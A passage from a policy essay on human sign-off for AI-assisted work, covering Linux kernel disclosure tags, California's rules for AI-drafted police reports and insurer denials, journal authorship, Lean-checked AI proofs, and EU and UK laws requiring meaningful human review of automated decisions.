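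Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for wanting so much detail. Developers could find the code a particular model had helped to write if a court ruling on copyright went against that model, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet (2026) would not guess whether either use would ever matter. In July he proposed a simpler tag, "Assisted-by: LLM", which the kernel's documentation had adopted by September. The new tag was easier to add but did not identify the model, so it was of little use for either purpose.

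Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported in October that about 10 percent of the 18,533 changes in the test versions of Linux 7.3 carried the tag. Developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. Another developer had pointed out in the same thread as Corbet that people can deny having used AI, and that maintainers have no definite proof. If AI had actually helped with half of the changes, about 44 percent of the untagged changes would have involved AI, so a maintainer could have inferred very little from a missing tag.

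By early November the requirement had disappeared from the kernel's documentation. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), developers still want to know how contributors made their patches, but they agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers see the cover letter when they need it, but it is less useful to someone investigating a defect years later because it is not part of the change's permanent description.

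LPAR, a critical blog, objects that nobody will now be able to tell whether AI introduced a given defect. That is a loss in principle, but a tag on one change in ten could not have answered the question either. LPAR also argues that the kernel's license will become unenforceable if it is mixed with unlabeled AI code, which US copyright law does not protect. This claim is overstated, since the kernel contains decades of code written by people.

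Torvalds opposed any rule against particular tools, and joked that developers might as well ban compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of a precisely written program, whereas a language model has to guess what an imprecise request means. Torvalds also thought that developers must understand what they are doing, and the kernel has kept that requirement. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors have to "understand and to be able to defend everything" they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review.

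Understanding is easier to test than AI use. A maintainer can ask why a patch locks a piece of memory at one point and not earlier, and a contributor who doesn't understand the patch will struggle to answer. She could paste the question into a chatbot, though, and the maintainer still has to spend time asking. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that one reviewer gave up the role because of the volume of poor AI patches. The resignation shows that reviewers are left with the extra work when contributors ignore the rule, though one case does not show that the rule has failed.

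### The officer is a witness

Some police departments use software that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. California regulated such reports in Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on October 10, 2025, and which is now section 13663 of the Penal Code. Every law enforcement agency in the state must have a policy that requires AI-assisted reports to name each AI program used and to include this sentence: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

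The officer who prepared the report must also sign it, verifying that he reviewed its contents and that the facts in it "are true and correct". Because this wording isn't qualified by the officer's knowledge or belief, he warrants that the facts are accurate, as signers do under Florida's clause on legal citations. But much of a police report records what other people said, and for those parts he warrants only that they said it. "The neighbor said the car was blue" is true if the neighbor said so, even if the car was green.

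An officer also differs from a lawyer or a programmer because he was present at the events the draft describes. He checks the draft partly against his own memory. Reading the draft can change that memory, but it can't change the published decisions a lawyer checks against.

Psychologists have studied this kind of contamination since the 1970s. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed people slides of a car accident that included either a stop sign or a yield sign. Participants then answered a questionnaire that mentioned the right sign to some and the wrong one to others. Later, 75 percent of those who had read about the right sign picked out the slide they had seen, compared with 41 percent of those who had read about the wrong one. Police work differs from this experiment because an officer sees a fight or an arrest rather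 than slides, and can often replay the footage. But the footage does not show everything he saw, or what he thought at the time.

Suppose an officer shouts "Stop reaching!" during an arrest, and a system that has only the audio writes that the suspect reached for his waistband. The officer reads this that evening, finds that it fits his memory, and signs. He may be sincere, but his report is no longer independent evidence of what he perceived at that moment, and whether he used force lawfully may depend on that.

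The law requires the agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the bill, said this would let judges and defense lawyers see which parts were written by the officer and which by the AI. It had accused vendors of deliberately designing their tools to hide the difference. If an officer changed nothing in a four-page draft, a defense lawyer can ask how the officer checked it.

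The first draft does not show what the officer remembered before he read it. A better safeguard would be for the officer to dictate a short account first and for the agency to keep both. The law already covers systems that turn an officer's dictation into a report, so the equipment exists.

Under another clause, an AI draft does not count as an officer's statement. This is fair, since a lawyer should not be able to confront an officer with a sentence the AI wrote as though he had said it, though the lawyer can still ask why he changed it.

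The law sets no penalty for officers or agencies. It relies on agencies' own policies, and two large agencies have written to their staff about it. The San Diego Police Department (2025) forbids AI programs that it has not approved. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department reminds its members that they are responsible for the contents of any official report they generate. The law's definition of AI may also leave a gap, because it mentions systems that work from camera recordings or dictation. An officer who types his notes into an ordinary chatbot could argue that the law does not apply.

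In court, the main check is cross-examination, but most criminal cases end in a guilty plea before any officer testifies. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". The disclosure sentence does little about that unless somebody compares the report with the footage.

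In the best-known test of AI drafting, a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, officers who had AI help took about as long as those who did not (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024, *No Man's Hand*). Supporters expected AI drafting to save time, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted. The software has improved since the trial, which measured speed, not accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers could give officers the same staged incident, have some write unaided and others edit a draft with planted errors, and compare both sets of reports with a full recording.

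### "Full responsibility" for a paper

Most journals assign responsibility to authors in general terms. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the work. A chatbot cannot answer for the work, so journals do not accept one as an author, and the human authors are responsible for whatever it wrote. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication, has had a similar rule since 2023.

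An author who accepts responsibility for a paper agrees in advance that any errors are hers, but she doesn't certify that she has checked it. If the paper cites an invented article, she hasn't broken her word. Readers know whom to blame, but they can't infer that anyone opened the references.

Some conferences have added penalties. In August 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, told authors that they had to disclose their use of language models and were responsible for any falsehoods the models produced. The organizers could reject a paper without review if it broke these rules. A rejection could set an author back by months, which probably matters more to her than a $2,000 fine does to a lawyer.

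Invented citations are caught only if someone checks for them. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported about 100 in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had already accepted, normally after several reviewers had read each one. The organizers replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. This is a fair point, since an experiment can be sound even if the paper's citations are not, whereas a legal brief may have no support other than the cases it cites. But an invented reference is still good evidence that the authors did not check that part of the paper, and readers may reasonably wonder whether they checked the rest.

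### When a computer has checked the proof

In mathematics, software can now do most of the checking. The program Lean verifies proofs step by step once they are translated into its formal language. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model had found the proofs, people had written them up with its help, and the model had then translated them into Lean, which accepted the proofs of all ten main results.

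People don't need to certify that those formal statements follow from Lean's axioms, but they still have to establish that the statements mean what the papers say. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish between the statement Lean checked, the theorem printed in the paper, and the achievement OpenAI advertised. Lean establishes only that the first is true. A person has to compare it with the printed theorem and judge separately whether the result is as new and important as OpenAI's announcement suggests. For example, reviewers accepted the proof of a result on a function called the permanent, but thought the write-up should distinguish more clearly between its new constructions and existing methods.

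The audit drew on 18 reviews of individual chapters and found no confirmed error in any main result. The reviews varied in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one review. The Sienickis had also helped run the project and contributed to some of the reviews, so they were partly assessing their own work.

One of the reviews wrongly reported an error in the chapter on quantum information. The reviewers thought a condition referred to the probability of success when it should have referred to the probability of failure. In the original, a bar over the symbol marked it as failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Like Wells Fargo's signers, they had relied on a secondhand version instead of the original.

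Another reviewer asked for a major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because its analytic passages were too compressed to check. Lean had already accepted the formal proof, so the objection was about whether people could follow the written argument. A theorem can therefore be known to be true before anyone can honestly certify that they understand why.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) turns this comparison into a procedure. It distinguishes a *claim* in a paper, the *artifact* that a tool checks, such as a Lean statement or a statistical script, and the tool's *verdict*. A good tool makes the step from artifact to verdict reliable, but not the step from claim to artifact. In a published Lean version of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, one estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the text had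 m + 4. Lean accepts such a version because it doesn't check whether the code matches the text.

Their procedure has a human state the claims before any tool runs, review how the system interpreted them, rule on every mismatch an audit finds, and accept or reject the final verdicts. To help, the system translates each artifact back into an ordinary sentence. The audit also changes one assumption at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes when it should fail, the artifact was not using that assumption.

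A small trial tested the system on the claim that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the system split the claim in two. Lean disproved that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it is 0.37 after rounding. Only the person who wrote the claim could say which version she meant. The trial had just two claims and stopped before the audit, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how many mismatches a human would catch.

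Eigner and colleagues also rely on a proof by other researchers that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into formal language is faithful. Software could still catch most unfaithful translations, and the proof does not show that people can always tell. A human author has the advantage of knowing what she meant. But if an AI system wrote both the paper and the formal statement, no human intended a meaning for either, so the person who signs can certify only that the formal statement matches what a competent reader would take the printed theorem to say.

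Comparing a theorem's statement in Lean with the one in the manuscript is much less work than checking the proof, because a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, though the reader must also check the definitions it depends on. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 more AI-generated manuscripts in 372 families, with Lean versions of about 42 percent of the main results. If all 372 families had Lean versions and a specialist needed four hours to compare the statements in each, the work would take about 37 working weeks, or a couple of months for a small team. For results without a Lean version, somebody still has to check the proof.

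### Approval without authorship

A name on a paper has traditionally meant both "I wrote this" and "I stand behind it". Kornai (2026), in *ClawXiv*, proposes separating the two. He argues that when an AI system produces a substantial draft and a human makes only small corrections, her signature is false as a claim of authorship but honest as an approval, meaning that she has reviewed the work and released it in its current state.

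Under Kornai's scheme, the AI draft becomes a bottom layer that nobody can alter. Each person who edits the text adds and signs a layer that records their changes. The person who releases the paper then signs the whole stack to approve the result and attest that the layers record its history accurately. Someone who signed an early layer does not endorse later changes. Kornai had designed this part of the system but not yet built it. California's rule on first drafts is similar but simpler, requiring the agency to keep the AI draft and the officer to sign the final version.

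The record of layers matters because a signature alone can't prove authorship, and neither can proof that a person typed the words. In *Witnessd*, Condrey (2026) describes software that uses keystroke timing to show that a person typed a document, but acknowledges that someone who retypes a chatbot's answer will pass.

| Signature | Origin | Understanding | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel "Signed-off-by" | Right to submit the code | Required by a separate rule | Not certified |
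| Kernel "Reviewed-by" | Not certified | Technical review | No known serious problem, no guarantee |
| California officer | AI programs named in the report | Contents reviewed | Facts are "true and correct" |
| Medical journal author | Substantial contribution | Drafting or critical review, and approval | Responsibility accepted |
| Sign-off on a Lean proof | Not certified | The formal statement means what the paper says | Lean proves the formal statement |
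| Kornai's approval | History of the layers | Reviewed in its current state | Not certified |

Kornai's distinction would fix a problem with the journals' rules. If an AI system does the research and writes the paper, and a human only reads and approves it, the paper has no eligible author under the ICMJE's conditions, because the human has not contributed enough and the AI system cannot answer for the work. Journals could let the human sign as the approver, which would be more accurate than exaggerating her contribution so that she can be listed as an author.

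But "I approve" can mean as little as the approvals by Cigna's doctors did, so an approver should also say what she checked, for instance that she opened every reference, reran the analysis or compared the Lean statement with the theorem. The kernel's "Reviewed-by" line comes close, because it stands for a written description of the review.

A court reading a police report wants to know what the officer saw, and he can't supply that by approving an account he didn't write, however carefully he reads it. He would have to mark which statements he remembers, which he took from the footage and which he has only from the AI's draft. No statements should remain in the last group when he signs.

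## Do laws requiring human oversight of AI secure real review?

California police officers must vouch for the facts in an AI-drafted report, and Linux contributors must vouch for their right to submit the code. Most laws on human oversight of AI require only that a person take part in a decision about a loan, a job or a medical treatment, and that person usually makes no statement about what she checked. Such laws can still produce careful review under the right conditions, and the court cases on signatures suggest what those conditions are.

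### Six tests

1. Does the law define what the reviewer certifies? Rule 11 lists four things. The Fifth Circuit's proposed "approved by a human" left readers to guess what the human had done.
2. Does the reviewer have the time, information and skill to check? Arnold Levin could have read James Malone's file in an afternoon, but Wells Fargo's signers had seconds.
3. Can she refuse? A lawyer can decline to sign a brief. When a Wells Fargo manager began reading affidavits before signing them, her superiors ordered her to stop.
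4. Does she have a good reason to trust whatever she does not check herself? Business Guides' lawyers had one until three of their client's ten accusations collapsed.
5. Does somebody judge the review by an objective standard, and is there a record to judge it from? Sincerity has not been enough under Rule 11 since 1983, and Heather Hersh fared badly because she could not show how she had checked her brief.
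6. Do the consequences fall on those who control these conditions? The rule-makers made law firms share liability in 1993 because firms can prevent violations.

Failing one test can make passing the others pointless. A skilled reviewer with an hour for each file only adds delay if she cannot refuse. The last test has the weakest support from the courts, because judges in the AI cases have excused some firms that had good policies on paper.

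### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The Act divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organization that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mostly a rule about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support.

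These articles are strongest on the overseer's power to refuse, because she must be able to disregard the system "in any particular situation". She also has some grounds for trusting the system, because other parts of the Act require providers to test their systems and state how accurate they are.

Neither article mentions time. The "necessary support" might include it, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A benefits office could train its reviewers well, give them full authority to overrule the system, and still assign each of them 400 files a day. A regulator could object that the reviewers lacked support, but it would have to make that case without a legal minimum to cite. The provider could set a minimum in its instructions, such as ten minutes per review, and deployers would have to comply, but a provider that sells its product on speed has little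 reason to do so.

The overseer does not certify anything either. In most cases the logs record what the system did, so a deployer can keep them faithfully without learning whether anyone opened the applicant's file. Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

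It is also unclear how a regulator would decide whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button and that the reviewer attended a course. Finding out whether she notices wrong answers takes an experiment, and the result may not hold in an office with twice the workload. Checklists are probably good enough for rejecting hopeless arrangements, such as one in which the reviewer never sees the evidence, but they cannot show that a plausible arrangement works.

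None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed that July, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. In the recitals to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They also softened companies' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which is now a duty to take measures that support such understanding. This change matters less for overseers of high-risk systems, who must still be competent.

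### Two people for one face

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which usually means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The system's logs must also record who verified the match, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a signature.

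How much the second person adds depends on how independent her mistakes are of the first person's. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and the first verifier wrongly accepts 20. If the second is equally good and her mistakes are unrelated to his, she will accept 4 of those 20. But a face that resembles the suspect's to one person will often resemble it to another. If she accepts 60 percent of those 20 instead, 12 false matches remain.

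The second verifier may do even worse if she knows that the first has already said yes. The word "separately" suggests that each must decide alone, but the article does not expressly require hiding the first answer from the second verifier. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both can work for the same organization, and one can be the person operating the system.

The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards are the most obvious users of this technology, and they can detain people. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them from basing a decision with adverse legal effects *solely* on the system's output, but one person's involvement may be enough to satisfy that.

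### What counts as "solely" automated?

The word "solely" also limits an older law that applies more widely, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, it has given people across the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes.

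An obvious way around the article is to have an employee click "approve" at the end. Regulators have tried to prevent this by asking whether the human involvement is meaningful, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) uses the same test to define the restricted decisions. In April 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had dismissed drivers over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown the staff's qualifications.

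In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice addressed a different gap in the *SCHUFA* case. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank made the decisions. The bank could have replied that one of its employees had decided, so nobody would have been responsible for an automated decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency that controls the score, as well as on whoever signs the refusal letter.

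The court did not explain how much reliance on the score is too much. The German court that referred the case had said that a bad score almost always led to refusal, but a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether a bank was careful. A better test would be whether the bank's employee had evidence besides the score, and whether she refused fewer applicants with bad scores when that evidence favored them.

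Companies that ignore Article 22 can face large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud and low customer ratings (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The fine is on the company, not a reviewer. The case shows little about token review, because the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews.

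### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but looser rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data such as medical records.

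Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define that phrase, but the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, comes close to a definition in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer must look at the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the decision. She must do so for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organization should keep a record of how she was involved.

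The ICO also rejects system design and spot checks as substitutes for individual review. Design happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person, and spot checks leave the other decisions unreviewed. If Utah's acne pilot took place in Britain, most prescriptions in its final stage would count as solely automated. That classification seems right even if reviewers find no errors in the prescriptions they sample.

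Some of the guidance is less convincing. In one example, the ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when a manager reviews the data from an automatic clocking-in system and then warns an employee for lateness. But if the clock is wrong, the manager can only discover the error by asking the employee or checking something other than the clock's data.

Another passage in the ICO's guidance could exclude systems like Cigna's PxDx. The ICO considers that a system does not make its own decision if it merely applies a rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An insurer could argue that a list matching tests to diagnoses is the same kind of rule. The patient could answer that the system, unlike a card reader, analyzes his medical information. The patient's argument is better, but the guidance would benefit from an example.

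The guidance is also still a draft. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, called the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The Act lets ministers decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a given arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to rule out 1.2-second reviews or to declare them sufficient.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision counts as "entirely" automated only if no human has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed thousands of foreclosure documents a month, would have met this test because he had the opportunity to reject each one.

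The British rules affect employers' incentives in two ways. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that organizations must also provide it. A company that claims meaningful human involvement avoids the special safeguards for automated decisions, so it has a reason to exaggerate that involvement. But because automation is now mostly legal, the company has less to lose by admitting that no human was involved. Applicants learn more from an honest notice that a computer made the decision and a person can review it on request than from the signature of someone who did not look. However, only people who ask will get a review.

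Many organizations seem not to have met even the old standard. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a study of recruitment, notes that the regulator had long warned against "rubber stamp" reviews. Yet the ICO found that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organizations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Clearer wording may help, but earlier warnings seem not to have been enough.

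### California's doctors

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The law bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. That professional must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

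This is more specific than "meaningful involvement" because it lists what the reviewer has to look at. Sign-offs as fast as those alleged at Cigna would break it. Insurers in California already had to give the treating doctor the clinical reasons for a denial and the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can therefore call the reviewer and ask about the case, which is rarely possible when the "human in the loop" is anonymous.

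The law restricts denials but lets software approve care, which is a good use of reviewers' limited attention. A wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, whereas an approval grants a request from a doctor who has usually examined the patient. The insurer also has a financial interest in denying care, so denials need an independent check more than approvals do.

SB 1120 still sets no minimum review time, and it allows an AI system to recommend a denial that a physician then reviews. She may follow a bad recommendation even with the whole file open. The system could also draft the "clinical reasons" for her, so a well-written denial letter is weak evidence that she thought about the patient. Regulators can inspect the software and penalize the insurer, and insurers must periodically review how the software performs. But the law does not require insurers to measure how often their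 physicians miss the software's mistakes.

| Test | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | UK Act and draft guidance | California SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined certification | No | No | No | Partly: a named professional gives clinical reasons |
| Time, information, skill | No rule on time | Not specified | No rule on time | No minimum time |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Only through interpretation | Yes | Yes |
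| Ground for trust | Provider's tests and stated accuracy | Not specified | Reviewer must understand the system's limits | Periodic review of the software |
| Objective standard and record | Technical standards late, system logs | Influence of the automated output, no record of review | Draft criteria, record of involvement | Listed evidence, written reasons |
| Consequences for those in control | Fines on companies | Fines on companies | Fines on companies | Penalties on insurers |

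All four laws are fairly strong on consequences but weak on certification and time. They can punish a company for poor review, but a regulator has to prove that the review was poor, and the reviewer's own statement of what she did would be useful evidence.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good.

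Burnham's phrase "step in" leaves most of the difficult questions open. Burnham has not specified who would do it, what evidence they would see, how quickly they would have to act, or whether a developer's employee could halt a valuable project against her managers' wishes. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the agreement. A statement of principle does not need to settle every detail, and Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that improves itself, not with loan refusals. The independent checks are the most promising part, because an outsider could test whether people at a company can notice a fault and stop the system. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

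### A safeguard that makes things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks these laws are a mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that people can. Experiments suggested that people often can't. He argued that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

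The second part of his argument is more troubling: useless review can do harm, so requiring it by law just in case carries a risk. Suppose caseworkers without AI wrongly refuse 3 percent of benefit claims, and a proposed AI system would wrongly refuse 6 percent. Critics object, but the government approves the system after the agency promises that a human will review every refusal. The reviewers catch a sixth of the wrongful refusals, so 5 percent of claims are still wrongly refused. That is better than the system alone, but claimants are worse off than before because the promise of review persuaded the government to adopt the system.

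The evidence since 2021 is less discouraging than the research Green relied on. Swedish radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Much of Green's evidence also concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't check by looking something up. So his criticism applies most strongly where the reviewer can only compare the system's prediction with her own guess.

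Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

An agency could collect such evidence with fairly little work by planting errors among realistic test cases. Without planted errors, if the system got 1 case in 100 wrong, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 cases to encounter 200 errors. The agency should also have some caseworkers decide the same cases without the system, since the calculation about benefit claims depends on that comparison.

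The main difficulty is that conditions may change after approval. A year later, reviewers who had ten minutes per case in the test may have only one, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Approval should therefore cover only the workload and model that the agency tested, and lapse if either changes significantly. Public approval also suits a benefits agency better than a bank, though a regulator could examine a bank's evidence instead. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, but it does not require deployers to show that their own reviewers catch errors at the pace the deployers set.

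### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls someone a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not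 to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez had some control, since she could have put the phone away, and that makes the case a better guide than one with a blameless operator. She neglected her job, but Uber had designed it in a way that made neglect predictable. Of the two, only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

The lawyers in the AI cases mostly do not fit Elish's description. Richard Rollo led his firm's trial of the tool that misled him, and he had no quota. An insurance doctor who must sign off on hundreds of denials an hour would fit much better. The laws compared here mostly avoid the problem officially by fining companies, but a company can still fire the reviewer after a scandal and keep the quota.

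It is fairer to match blame to what each person controlled than to exempt reviewers from all blame, which would give them less reason to take care. A reviewer who claims to have read a file she never opened has lied, whatever her workload. If she read it as carefully as the quota allowed and missed something, the manager who set the quota should answer for the error. This works only if somebody recorded the quota and she could complain about it without losing her job.

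### No opponent and no judge

Lawyers who sign court papers are unusual reviewers. They can lose their licenses, and they can turn work down. Opposing counsel is paid to look for their mistakes, and a judge can demand a public explanation. A bank employee who approves an AI system's refusals typically has no such license, cannot choose which cases she reviews, and has no opponent trying to prove her wrong.

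The applicant might challenge a decision, but he is less able to do so than opposing counsel. He may not know that AI was involved, though the EU's *Article 26* will require deployers to tell people about high-risk systems used in decisions about them. He seldom sees the evidence, and the sum at stake may not justify hiring a lawyer. If the system wrongly approves him, he has no reason to complain. The case against Uber began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, whom a human rights association had brought together, and the fine came six years later. A single applicant with a bad credit score would have been much less likely to prompt an investigation.

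A law that simply copied "reasonable inquiry" from Rule 11 would therefore achieve less outside court. Judges have defined that phrase through hundreds of disputes, nearly all of which began because somebody noticed a bad court filing. Without somebody to notice bad work, a reviewer can fall short of the standard for years, and her records are of little use if nobody reads them.

California's health insurers come closest to the conditions in court. The reviewer has a license, the treating doctor may argue with her, and patients can take many denials to an independent medical review. For most other decisions, a regulator would have to take the opponent's place by rechecking a random sample. The regulator could learn more than a judge, who sees one brief at a time and little of a lawyer's other work. Because a lender makes thousands of similar decisions, a sample would show how often its reviewers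 let errors through.
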